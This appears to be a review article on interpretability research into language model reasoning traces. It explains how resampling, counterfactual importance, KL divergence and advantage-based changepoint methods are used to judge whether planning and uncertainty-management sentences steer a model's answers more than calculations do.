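# Planning and uncertainty-management sentences as pivotal steps in language model reasoning

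## Reasoning traces, kinds of sentence and what it means for one to matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Such a model may respond to a competition mathematics problem with thousands of words of attempts, calculations, second thoughts and checks, followed by a short solution. Since 2025 researchers have studied which sentences in a trace influence the answer, and much of that work concerns sentences that set a plan or express doubt.

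Models wrote intermediate steps before anyone trained them specifically to do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that prompting a large model to write such steps improved its results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Reasoning models learn to write them by attempting problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of output that ended in a correct answer more likely. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format and without human-written reasoning to copy. Reflection and self-verification, including passages that open with words like "Wait, let me reconsider", appeared during that training although nobody had asked for them. According to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), many models increasingly try out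 branches, revise steps and correct themselves when training mainly rewards the final answer.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1, a process called distillation. These models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and several of the experiments on individual sentences use them.

### One prompt, many traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities from the longer text. The same text always yields the same probabilities, so only the draw is random. But a different token early on, such as "Wait" instead of "So", changes the probabilities of everything after it.

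Temperature and top-p control how much the draw can vary. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the study that put forward the claim about plans and doubt, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which still allow plenty of variation. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. At 0.6, two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to about 0.66 and 0.34. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely tokens.

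A single trace is therefore one sample from a very large set of traces the model could have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that one sample is not enough to work out what caused an answer. Nobody can write down the whole distribution, since traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. But a researcher can cut a trace at a chosen sentence, keep the beginning and let the model continue from there many times. This is called resampling, and each continuation to a final answer is called a rollout. If 70 of 100 rollouts from the same cut end in the answer 20, the model's probability of answering 20 from that point is about 0.7.

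For example, in one trace from *Thought Anchors*, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first gets 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front does not count. In sentence 13 (counting from 0), the model proposes calculating the number's decimal value and working out the binary length from that. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled from this position, the model sometimes proposed the decimal conversion again in other words, sometimes began converting digit by digit, and sometimes wrote only that it should think about the conversion process. Some of these rollouts ended in the correct answer and some did not.

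Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a formal version. A trace for a prompt x is a sequence of steps a₁, a₂, …, a_T. The state before step t is the prompt joined to all the earlier steps:

s_t = x ∘ a₁ ∘ … ∘ a_{t−1}

Here ∘ means joining pieces of text end to end. For any state, the model defines a probability distribution over completions, and a rollout is one draw from it. Researchers choose what counts as a step. Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, whereas Bogdan and colleagues split them into sentences. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar explain that they chose sentences because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and because one sentence often states a single proposition. They call sentences a reasonable starting point and accept that another unit may be better.

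### Eight kinds of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues sorted sentences into eight categories to compare them by function. Their examples below all come from an imagined problem about the area of a circle. The shares come from 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 generated for ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example | Share |
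|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Carries out algebra, arithmetic or other manipulation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail of the problem without calculating | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | States or chooses what to do next | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | 15.5% |
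| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | 14.0% |
| Problem setup | Parses or rephrases the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" | 0.7% |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | "So the area is 25π square cm…" | About 14.6%, together with self checking |
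| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct." | See result consolidation |

The 14.6% is the remainder after subtracting the other six shares from 100%. The shares come from ten mathematics problems, each of which the model solved in only 25 to 75% of attempts. Easier problems, or problems outside mathematics, could well give different shares.

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels. It received the problem and the whole trace, divided into numbered sentences, and returned labels for each sentence and a list of the earlier sentences that sentence depended on. The instructions allowed more than one label per sentence and included an "unknown" label for sentences that fit no category, though the analysis places each sentence in a single category.

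The labels in the hexadecimal trace are mostly what a reader would expect, but the boundaries between categories are unclear. "Let me check that" is labeled uncertainty management, while "Wait, let me check my calculations again" is labeled self checking. "Wait, 66666 in hex" is labeled fact retrieval, so the word "Wait" does not determine the category. An average for plan generation combines different kinds of sentence. In this trace, the category includes the proposal to convert the number to decimal, which changes the approach to the whole problem, and "Let me compute each term", which announces the next few lines of arithmetic. It also includes the guess that leading zeros might explain a discrepancy, which a human annotator might call a hypothesis.

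The scheme builds on one by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They examined 100 reasoning chains from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and settled on six behaviours:

- initialising, or restating the task
- deduction
- adding knowledge
- testing examples
- estimating uncertainty
- backtracking

In an annotated example from Venhoff and colleagues, R1 works on a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. Its remark that one idea "might be a stretch" counts as uncertainty, and a sentence that opens with "Wait" and tries a new reading of the riddle counts as backtracking. Bogdan and colleagues later put both behaviours into one category, uncertainty management, and added another for plans. GPT-4o did the labelling in both studies, though Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes marked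 behaviours that were absent and missed others that were present.

Later researchers have reused the eight categories and also replaced them. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) applies nearly the same labelling instructions to mathematics problems in several languages. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) instead represents a trace as a network, with eight labels for the pieces of text and fourteen for the links between them. Planning is still a label for text, but uncertainty is a label for the link between a piece of text and a later reflection that expresses doubt about it. A result about "uncertainty sentences" therefore depends on how the text is divided up.

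Bogdan and colleagues claim that plans and expressions of doubt direct a reasoning trace, while calculation and recall mostly follow from them. Plan generation and uncertainty management make up 29.5% of the sentences in their data, against 52.8% for active computation and fact retrieval, so on this view the less common sentences have more influence on the answer. The hexadecimal trace makes the idea plausible. Once it includes a plan to convert to decimal, the sentences giving the powers of 16, the products and the sum are overdetermined, meaning that the model would almost always produce their content anyway, given what came before. A plan or a change of mind tends to come where the trace could have gone another way. Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence with outsized influence on the rest of the trace and the answer a thought anchor. Their claim concerns averages over categories, so it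 allows for plans that have no effect and for calculations that determine the answer.

### Three meanings of "does this step matter?"

Whether the claim is true depends on what it means for a sentence to matter, and researchers have meant different things by it.

A sentence's counterfactual importance is the difference between the final answers in two sets of rollouts, one that keeps the sentence and one that replaces it with a sentence that has a different meaning. It shows whether the answer would change if the model had written something else at that point. Since all the later text can vary, the measure includes the effect of calculations the sentence leads to, even if the sentence contains no calculation itself.

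A sentence's forced-answer importance is how much it changes the answer the model would give immediately. To measure it, a researcher interrupts the trace just before the sentence and makes the model answer at once, does the same just after the sentence, and compares the answers. The model has no chance to act on a plan before it answers, so a planning sentence counts as important only if merely stating the plan shifts the answer.

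Whether a step is logically needed depends on the argument, so a person can often settle it by reading the trace, without running the model. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating the Boolean expression "(true or false) and (not false)". The ordinary method requires working out the first bracket. But a strong model may reach the correct answer from any point in its trace. The sentence that evaluates the bracket then has zero advantage, meaning that including it does not change the probability of a correct answer. Du and colleagues consider the zero correct because the sentence contributed nothing to predicting the outcome, even though the argument requires it.

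These questions can have different answers for the same sentence. In the hexadecimal trace, sentence 41 concludes that the number has 18 + 1 = 19 binary digits. A model forced to answer just before that sentence might still say 20, and just after it would probably say 19, so the sentence should matter a lot to the immediate answer. But the preceding lines have already placed the relevant logarithm between 18 and 19, so nearly any continuation would soon reach 19. Sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal, probably would not change the immediate answer, but with a different sentence in its place, the model might well have left the figure of 20 uncorrected. Neither sentence is logically necessary for solving the problem, since one can reach 19 by writing the first digit as 0110 and dropping the zero, although sentence 41 is necessary for the route this trace takes. These are expectations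 from reading the trace, and only an experiment can show whether the model behaves this way. If they are right, two studies could rank the same sentences in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### KL divergence

Counterfactual and forced-answer importance both require a number for how far apart two sets of answers are. Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure from information theory. Let P(a) be the probability of answer a without the sentence and Q(a) its probability with the sentence. Then:

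D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a problem, 20 and 19. Without a certain sentence, 70% of rollouts end in 20 and 30% in 19. With the sentence, 20% end in 20 and 80% in 19. The answer 20 contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.88, and the answer 19 contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8), or about −0.29. The divergence is therefore about 0.58 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

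The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping P and Q in the example gives about 0.53. It also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. If 19 is the correct answer, the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 80%; if 20 is correct, it cut accuracy from 70% to 20%. The divergence is 0.58 in both cases, and it would be 0.58 even if both answers were wrong and accuracy stayed at zero. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection, that movement among irrelevant answers can inflate the figure.

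In practice, P and Q are estimates from a limited number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.7 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so two samples from the same distribution will usually show some divergence. If a rare answer appears a few times without the sentence and never with it, the formula divides by zero and the divergence becomes infinite unless the analyst first adds a small amount to every count.

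## Resampling experiments that first singled out plans and doubt

Bogdan and colleagues first identified planning and uncertainty-management sentences as pivotal by resampling reasoning traces at each sentence in turn. Earlier researchers had resampled text at individual tokens where it could fork. Because Bogdan's team worked with whole sentences, they could group the sentences by function and average the results for each group.

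### Ten problems and twenty traces

The main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics questions, and chose ten hard problems that it solved in 25 to 75% of attempts. They needed problems with mixed results because, if a model always gives the same answer, the rollouts with and without a sentence all end the same way and every sentence scores zero.

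For each problem, the team generated one trace that ended in the correct answer and one that ended in a wrong answer.

They sampled 100 rollouts from the point just before each sentence. The rollouts that keep sentence 13, for example, need no separate run because they are the ones sampled just before sentence 14. Even so, resampling at every sentence of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences takes about 288,000 rollouts (20 × 144 × 100), many of them thousands of tokens long. Macar and colleagues call this amount of computation the main limitation of resampling, and it probably explains why the study covers only ten problems.

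The analysis leaves out sentences that come after the answer has settled, meaning that more than 98% of rollouts already end in the same answer. A trace can continue well past that point with checks and restatements, nearly all of which would score close to zero and pull down the averages of categories that occur mostly near the end.

### Keeping only replacements with a different meaning

The simplest score for a sentence compares all the answers from the two sets of rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues call it resampling importance:

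resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) )

Here D is the KL divergence, A is the final answer in rollouts that keep the sentence, and A′ is the final answer in rollouts that start just before it. When a rollout starts before the sentence, the model often writes the same sentence again, perhaps in other words. Those rollouts don't show what would have happened without the sentence, and they make the two sets of answers look more alike.

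This dilution can be severe. The sentence in the earlier example changes the shares of the answers 20 and 19 from 70% and 30% to 20% and 80%, a divergence of 0.58 nats. If the model writes that sentence again in 90 of 100 rollouts, only 25% of the resampled set ends in 20 (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%), and resampling importance is about 0.007. Two samples of 100 rollouts from the same distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average, so noise would hide the effect.

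Du and colleagues prove a general version of this for advantage, the signed change in the probability of an answer. Advantage compares a step with whatever the model would write on average at that point, which includes the step itself. If the model writes step a in state s with probability π(a | s), the advantage of a over all other steps is:

adv_other(s, a) = adv(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

The value of a state is a weighted average of its value after a, with weight π, and its value after other steps, with weight 1 − π. Subtracting that average from the value after a leaves 1 − π times the difference between the value after a and the value after other steps. In the example, the sentence changes the probability of 19 by 5 percentage points on the plain comparison, and dividing by 1 − π, which is 0.1, gives 50 points. KL divergence shrinks even faster, because for small changes it grows roughly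 with the square of the change.

Counterfactual importance avoids the dilution by using only the rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning:

counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

S is the original sentence, T is the sentence the model wrote in its place, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning.

A program has to make that judgement for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Bogdan and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small network that converts a sentence into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. Sentences on similar subjects tend to get similar embeddings. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is:

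cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. The researchers chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between originals and replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, although the share varies widely between sentences.

The threshold therefore depends on the data, not on a judgment about when two sentences differ in meaning. This could be a particular problem for calculations. The trace about the hexadecimal number contains the line "6×65536=393216". If the model wrote 393206 instead, the embedding would probably hardly change and the filter would discard the replacement as a repeat, even though such a slip is the most obvious way for a calculation to change an answer. With plans, the more likely error is letting repeats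 through, since a short and a long wording of the same plan might have a similarity below 0.8. The repeats would then dilute the plan's score. Both errors lower scores, and it is not clear which category loses more.

### The ranking of the categories

Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher average counterfactual importance than active computation and fact retrieval. But when the same team made the model answer immediately, active computation had the largest effect.

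The main comparison covers only the five most common categories. When all eight are included, problem setup has moderately high importance, self checking has low importance and final answer emission has the lowest. Checking and doubting are similar in ordinary language, but "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" belongs to a high-importance category and "Let me verify" to a low-importance one. This contrast may partly reflect the labelling, since GPT-4o assigned the categories and did so inconsistently in the hexadecimal trace. Problem setup also doesn't fit a simple account in which important sentences steer the reasoning, because its sentences restate the question yet score well above self checking.

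An early version of *Thought Anchors* shows the ranking as plotted averages of counterfactual importance, without a significance test for the differences. The traces contain roughly 450 plans and 940 calculations before the settled parts are removed, but sentences from the same trace are not independent observations because they share a problem, an approach and often a mistake. A cautious test would treat the ten problems as the units. If plans outscored calculations in all ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002 on a two-sided sign test), but it would still be plausible if they did so in only eight (p = 0.11).

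Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama. They used the same ten problems and sampling settings, with ten correct traces, ten incorrect traces and 100 rollouts per sentence, as before. Plans and expressions of doubt again ranked above calculations and recalled facts. These category results are again plotted averages, and the team's significance tests on this model concern how strongly later text attends to each kind of sentence.

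Repeating the result in a second model makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one network. It's weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because both models learned from R1's output and may have learned the same patterns of planning and doubt. Both were also tested on the same ten problems, which the team had selected using the first model's success rate.

### The turn in the hexadecimal trace

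The problem about the binary length of the hexadecimal number 66666 gives an example of a high score. The model reaches its first answer, 20 bits, in sentence 8. Sentence 9 is a question about whether multiplying by four is always right, sentence 10 is a tentative yes, and sentence 11 repeats the answer of 20. Sentence 12 is a proposal to check this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero.

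The proportion of rollouts that end in the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting to decimal. This sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point does not reveal the rise.

The model expands the number as 6 × 16⁴ + 6 × 16³ + 6 × 16² + 6 × 16 + 6, which equals 419,430. This is between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it has 19 binary digits.

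Doubt alone did not raise accuracy here. GPT-4o labelled sentences 9 and 12 as uncertainty management, and sentence 12 even mentions the leading zero that caused the error, but accuracy was still falling at sentence 12.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13:

| Replacement | Answer the rollout reached |
|---|---|
| Try converting the number to decimal first | Correct |
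| Try converting the number step by step | Correct |
| Note that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Try converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |

The third replacement is surprising because it writes out the zero that should not count, yet the rollout still ended in a wrong answer. The decimal route may help because it gives 19 without the model having to notice the leading zero, and the conflict with 20 then makes it resolve the discrepancy. These are five single rollouts, though, and another from the same sentence could have ended differently.

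The first replacement restates the plan in sentence 13, so it is the kind that the filter is meant to remove.

The model reached 19 in sentence 41, wrote that this differed from 20, repeated the decimal conversion and got the same value. It wrote in sentence 66 that leading zeros might not count. Two sentences later it returned to 5 × 4 = 20, and sentence 71 was a question about which answer was correct. Sentence 13 had made the right answer much more likely, but the model could still have ended on 20 until sentence 73, after which every rollout ended in 19.

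### Effects of one sentence on another

Resampling can also measure how a sentence affects the text that follows. Bogdan and colleagues took a later sentence from the trace and calculated the proportion of rollouts that contained a similar sentence when the earlier sentence was kept. They then subtracted the proportion when a different sentence had replaced the earlier one. As before, the threshold for counting two sentences as similar was a cosine similarity of 0.8.

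Their main example is a problem about how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The trace they examined ends in the wrong answer. Sentence 12, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, increased the probability of "Starting with the 4's" in sentence 16 by 0.39, as expected for a plan and the work that follows from it. Sentence 63, which subtracts 98 from 187 to get 89, increased the probability of the next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. Sentence 83 expresses doubt with a proposal to check the hundreds place again, and it increased the probability of the sentence giving the final answer by 0.41.

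Plans and doubts influence calculations, but calculations can also influence doubts. A subtraction made the doubt about the total in sentence 64 more likely, and that doubt might not have appeared if the total had been smaller.

The correct answer to the problem is 90. The trace includes plenty of planning and doubt, but the model still got the answer wrong because it counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49 (4, 14, 24 and so on up to 484). Its other counts were right, including the one for the hundreds place, which it went back to check in sentence 83. That sentence had a large influence on how the trace ended but didn't bring the model closer to the correct answer.

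### Why calculations score low

Bogdan and colleagues attribute the ranking to overdetermination. For example, once the model plans to convert 66666 to decimal, it is very likely to write "6×256=1536" at some point, so that line can be necessary for the answer and still have little influence of its own.

The replacements support the first part of this account. When the model resampled a plan or an expression of doubt, the new sentence often had a different meaning. This happened less often with calculations and sentences that set up the problem.

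Overdetermination alone cannot explain why calculations score low after filtering, because counterfactual importance is computed only from rollouts in which the model wrote something different. Suppose the model writes a calculation 95% of the time, and that without it the probability of a correct answer would be 40 points lower. The unfiltered comparison would show a drop of only 2 points, but the filtered one would show the full 40. Calculations that mattered in this way would therefore score high after filtering, except where the alternatives differed only by digit errors that the embedding doesn't detect.

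The low filtered score therefore also suggests that the answer often stays the same even when a different sentence replaces the calculation. The model may do the same calculation a line later or reach the result by another route. Macar and colleagues observed that removed content often reappears later in a trace, and they developed a stricter measure to account for this. The original team acknowledges that it did not formally examine error correction or cases where several earlier sentences could each have produced the same step.

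The interpretation of the result for doubt also depends on what kinds of sentences replace the originals. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model usually replaced uncertainty management with more uncertainty management, and active computation with more active computation. It more often replaced plans and recalled facts with sentences from other categories. If the same holds for the replacements that pass the filter, the experiment mostly compares one expression of doubt with another. A high score then means that the content of the doubt matters, for example whether the model rechecks the units place or the hundreds place. It doesn't show that the answer would change if the model expressed no doubt.

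### Could something else produce the ranking?

Resampled plans and doubts vary more than resampled calculations, and that alone would raise their scores in a comparison without the filter. If two sentences have the same real effect, 0.58 nats, but the model writes something different in 70% of rollouts for one and 20% for the other, their resampling importance would be about 0.30 and 0.03. Counterfactual importance would be 0.58 for both because the filter keeps only the rollouts with a different sentence, so this objection has much less force against it. How much of the objection remains depends on how well the filter's measure, cosine similarity, tracks meaning.

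However, the filter can leave few replacements. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when, for example, fewer than ten survive, and Du and colleagues make the same criticism. Suppose the true shares are again 70% and 30% without a sentence, and 20% and 80% with it. With ten surviving replacements, the estimate is 0.58 nats if seven end in the answer 20, 0.22 if five do, and 1.15 if nine do. Chance alone often produces differences of two rollouts in ten.

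Du and colleagues also calculate how many rollouts a direct comparison needs. In the worst case, where the starting probability is near one half, a change in probability must be about 0.28 to be detected 80% of the time with 50 rollouts on each side. Detecting a change of 0.1 requires about 392 on each side. The table applies the same formula to 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and a varying number of surviving replacements. The last two columns give the average divergence expected from sampling noise when the sentence has no effect.

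| Surviving replacements | Smallest change detectable four times in five | Divergence from noise, 2 possible answers | Divergence from noise, 5 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.055 | 0.22 |

(The noise figures use the approximation (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m) for k reasonably common answers, where n and m are the numbers of rollouts.)

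Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of the random error in single scores, but not the upward bias, which arises because a KL divergence can never be negative and noise therefore adds to it. This bias is largest for calculations and problem setup, where few replacements survive. It should inflate the scores of calculations more than those of plans, yet plans still scored higher, which strengthens the central finding. The moderately high score for problem setup looks less secure, because it is subject to the same bias and the category makes up only 2.4% of sentences, or about 70 across all the traces.

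Position in the trace is harder to rule out as an explanation. A sentence has more room to change the outcome early on, when many answers are still possible, than later, when most rollouts already agree. Problem setup occurs on average about a tenth of the way through a trace and scores moderately high. Self checking tends to come in the second half and scores low, and final answer emission, about nine tenths of the way through, scores lowest. Position alone could produce that order, and noise could add to it, since the bias is larger when more answers are possible.

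Leaving out the settled part of each trace removes the most extreme cases, but a sentence can come late and still fall before the 98% threshold. Bogdan and colleagues plot each category's average importance against its average position, which shows roughly where in a trace each category tends to occur. A stricter comparison would match plans with calculations from the same part of the same trace. The hexadecimal case gives a little evidence of this kind, since accuracy fell through the calculations and doubts in sentences 6 to 12 and jumped at the plan in sentence 13. Position cannot explain a difference between neighbouring sentences, but one trace chosen for illustration does not show whether the same pattern holds in the other 19.

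The choice of problems may matter most. The researchers had a good reason to use problems that the model solves about half the time, but the model may go wrong in unusual places on such problems. If it fails because it picks a poor method, as with the hexadecimal number, the choice of method will have a large effect on the answer. On long multiplications or tedious counts, it might fail mainly through slips, and calculations could then matter more. The page-numbering trace suggests that the ten problems include some failures of this second kind, but there are too few problems to compare the two kinds of failure.

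The order may differ on other types of problem. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examines thought anchors in tasks where a model must reason from premises that contradict what it has learned about the world. Fact retrieval and uncertainty management dominated, which the paper attributes to models recalling facts that conflict with the premises and then struggling with the conflict. When a prompt first made the models acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, the main anchors were instead plan generation and active computation, which scored low on the ten MATH problems.

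## How far a step moves the odds of an answer

Bogdan's team based its ranking on ten problems and measured influence with KL divergence. Du and colleagues used 180 problems and about 6,100 responses, and measured how much each step raised or lowered the probability of one particular answer. Theirs appears to be the largest independent test of the claim about plans and doubt, although they mainly wanted to learn whether a reader can tell from the text which steps matter. Their results support the claim about doubt but not the one about plans. When the model reasons at length, calculations rank near the top.

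### Value and advantage

The measure comes from reinforcement learning. The value of a state s is the probability that a rollout from it ends in a chosen answer. If r is 1 for a rollout that ends in that answer and 0 for any other rollout, the value is the average of r:

V(s) = E[ r | s ]

The advantage of a step a is the value just after the step minus the value just before it:

A(s, a) = V(s ∘ a) − V(s)

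In the earlier example, the sentence that raised the share of rollouts ending in 19 from 30% to 80% has an advantage of +0.5 for 19 and −0.5 for 20.

Advantage can be measured for the correct answer or for the answer that the original trace gave. Du and colleagues call the second measure self-advantage and use it to compare kinds of step. If the trace's answer was wrong, a step with high self-advantage pushed the model towards that answer.

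Advantage averages to zero over all the steps the model might write at a given point, because V(s) is the average value of those steps. A step can therefore raise the odds only if the model could have written a worse one in its place.

Along one trace, the advantages also add up to a fixed total, since the value after each step is the value before the next:

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = V(end) − V(start)

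With self-advantage, the value at the end of a trace is 1. If the model would reach the same answer in 60% of attempts from the beginning, the changes across all the steps must add up to 0.4. That total is the same for a trace of 300 steps as for one of 30, so the average advantage per step is smaller in the longer trace.

### Detecting a consequential step

Du and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. In this mode, the model writes a long reasoning trace before its solution; otherwise it writes only the solution, which still has steps. They ran the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with thinking off, and also ran the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking on.

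The problems came from six benchmarks, 30 from each: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (a selection from the MATH dataset), the American competition AMC 23, and the harder AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each model gave ten responses per problem, for 1,800 responses per model. With thinking on, the team used only GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and dropped responses of more than 600 steps to save computation, which left 731 responses (81%). The dropped responses probably include many in which the model had difficulty and repeatedly changed approach, so the comparison may be missing some of the responses that express the most doubt.

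The researchers split each response at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts from every step. Since 50 rollouts give only a rough estimate, testing each step separately would produce many false alarms over a trace of several hundred steps. Du's team instead looked for changepoints, places where the value moves to a new level and stays there:

1. An algorithm called PELT divides the series of values into stretches with a roughly constant value. Each extra boundary incurs a penalty, which the team set high enough that at most 2% of series with no real change would get a boundary.
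2. The team pools the rollouts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts, which is enough to detect a jump of 0.1.
3. A boundary passes if the pooled rollouts imply a probability of at least 95% that the jump exceeds 0.1 in either direction.
4. The jump must also belong to one identifiable step. If a neighbouring step fits almost as well, the team discards the boundary.

Du and colleagues call a step "consequential" if it meets all of these requirements. The algorithm proposed 17,310 boundaries, of which 10,061 met the size requirement and 7,563 met them all, with a median jump of about 0.31.

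To check the changepoint labels, the team split the rollouts randomly into two halves, selected steps using one half and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again, compared with only 10% to 36% when the team tested steps one at a time. The changepoint labels are therefore far more dependable.

The procedure misses many smaller jumps. In simulations, it found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15. It also tends to attribute a rise that took place over five or ten steps to a single step. Du and colleagues estimate that such gradual movement affects between 4% and 13% of traces, and that it is most common in the model with thinking on. A kind of step that usually shifts the odds by a few points would rarely count as consequential, even if its average influence were high.

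### Doubt ranks high, planning does not

The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini sort steps into the eight categories that Bogdan and colleagues used, plus one for formatting, and then calculated the share of consequential steps in each category. The leaders in responses that ended correctly were:

| Setting | Categories most often consequential in correct responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking off, average over six benchmarks | Uncertainty management and self checking |
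| Thinking on, average over three benchmarks | Active computation and uncertainty management |
| Thinking on, AIME 24 | Uncertainty management |
| Thinking on, AIME 25 | Uncertainty management, then final answer emission |
| Thinking on, GSM8K | Active computation |

In incorrect responses, steps that state the final answer move the odds of that answer the most, whether thinking is on or off. Du and colleagues suggest that with thinking off, the model often makes up a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. With thinking on, several other kinds of step also contribute to wrong answers.

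Plan generation is not among the leaders in any of these comparisons. In correct responses, at least two other categories rank above it on average, both with thinking on and with thinking off.

Uncertainty management, by contrast, ranks high in nearly every setting. It comes first on both AIME competitions with thinking on, while active computation's average rank is partly due to GSM8K. The GSM8K figure for correct responses is based on few cases, because the model solves these school problems so reliably that its correct responses often contain no consequential step. With thinking off, the categories rank in largely the same order for all three model sizes on the harder benchmarks.

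This order is based on small samples, though. The model with thinking on produced about 600 consequential steps in total, an average of about 13 for each combination of the eight categories, three benchmarks and two outcomes. With thinking off, the models seldom express doubt or check their work, so the estimates for those categories have wide error bars.

The high rank of active computation is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. An overdetermined calculation should score even lower on advantage than on counterfactual importance, because advantage doesn't filter out repeats. A calculation can score well on advantage only if the model often writes something else at that point that leads to a different answer.

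Arithmetic slips are the most obvious possible explanation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters makes more of them than one with 14 billion, and Du and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, which makes unlikely digits more common. The advantage measure includes these slips, whereas the cosine filter would probably discard them.

A trace that Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, examined has a calculation of this kind. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) They measure value with the correct answer as the target, call it potential, and generally use 128 rollouts per point. In the trace, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model works on an optimisation problem about a box:

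- The value climbs while the model sets the problem up.
- It drops sharply when the model tries the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which does not give a tight bound here.
- It recovers when the model notices that two of the sides must be equal, and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation.
- It rises once more at a piece of simple arithmetic that the model tends to get wrong, although it had just done harder arithmetic reliably.

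The choice of the inequality is effectively a plan, and it greatly lowered the odds. So plans can have large effects, and the question is why they don't have them more often in the larger study.

Dilution by repeated plans is unlikely to explain the difference, because Bogdan and colleagues found that a resampled plan often differs in meaning from the original. The way the text is divided into steps is a more likely explanation. A passage between blank lines can contain both "Let me compute each term" and the computation, and the labelling model may well class the whole passage as computation. The choice of problems may also matter. Bogdan's team picked problems the model solved about half the time, while Du's benchmarks include many that a model almost always or almost never solves, and no plan can change those odds much.

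### How rare consequential steps are

With thinking off, about 1.8% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps are consequential (2.3% on AMC 23). With thinking on, about 0.5% are.

Most of that gap comes from length. The model writes hundreds of steps with thinking on and dozens with thinking off, but the total advantage available is no larger in the longer responses. Each response has about 1.3 consequential steps on average with thinking off and 0.8 with thinking on, although the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks. A long trace therefore typically has one step that clearly shifts the odds, or none.

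Responses to harder problems contain more consequential steps. Nearly all responses to AIME problems have at least one, compared with a smaller share of responses to GSM8K and MATH500 problems. Bachmann and colleagues likewise conclude that a few key steps account for most of a problem's difficulty.

### Reasoning mode on and off

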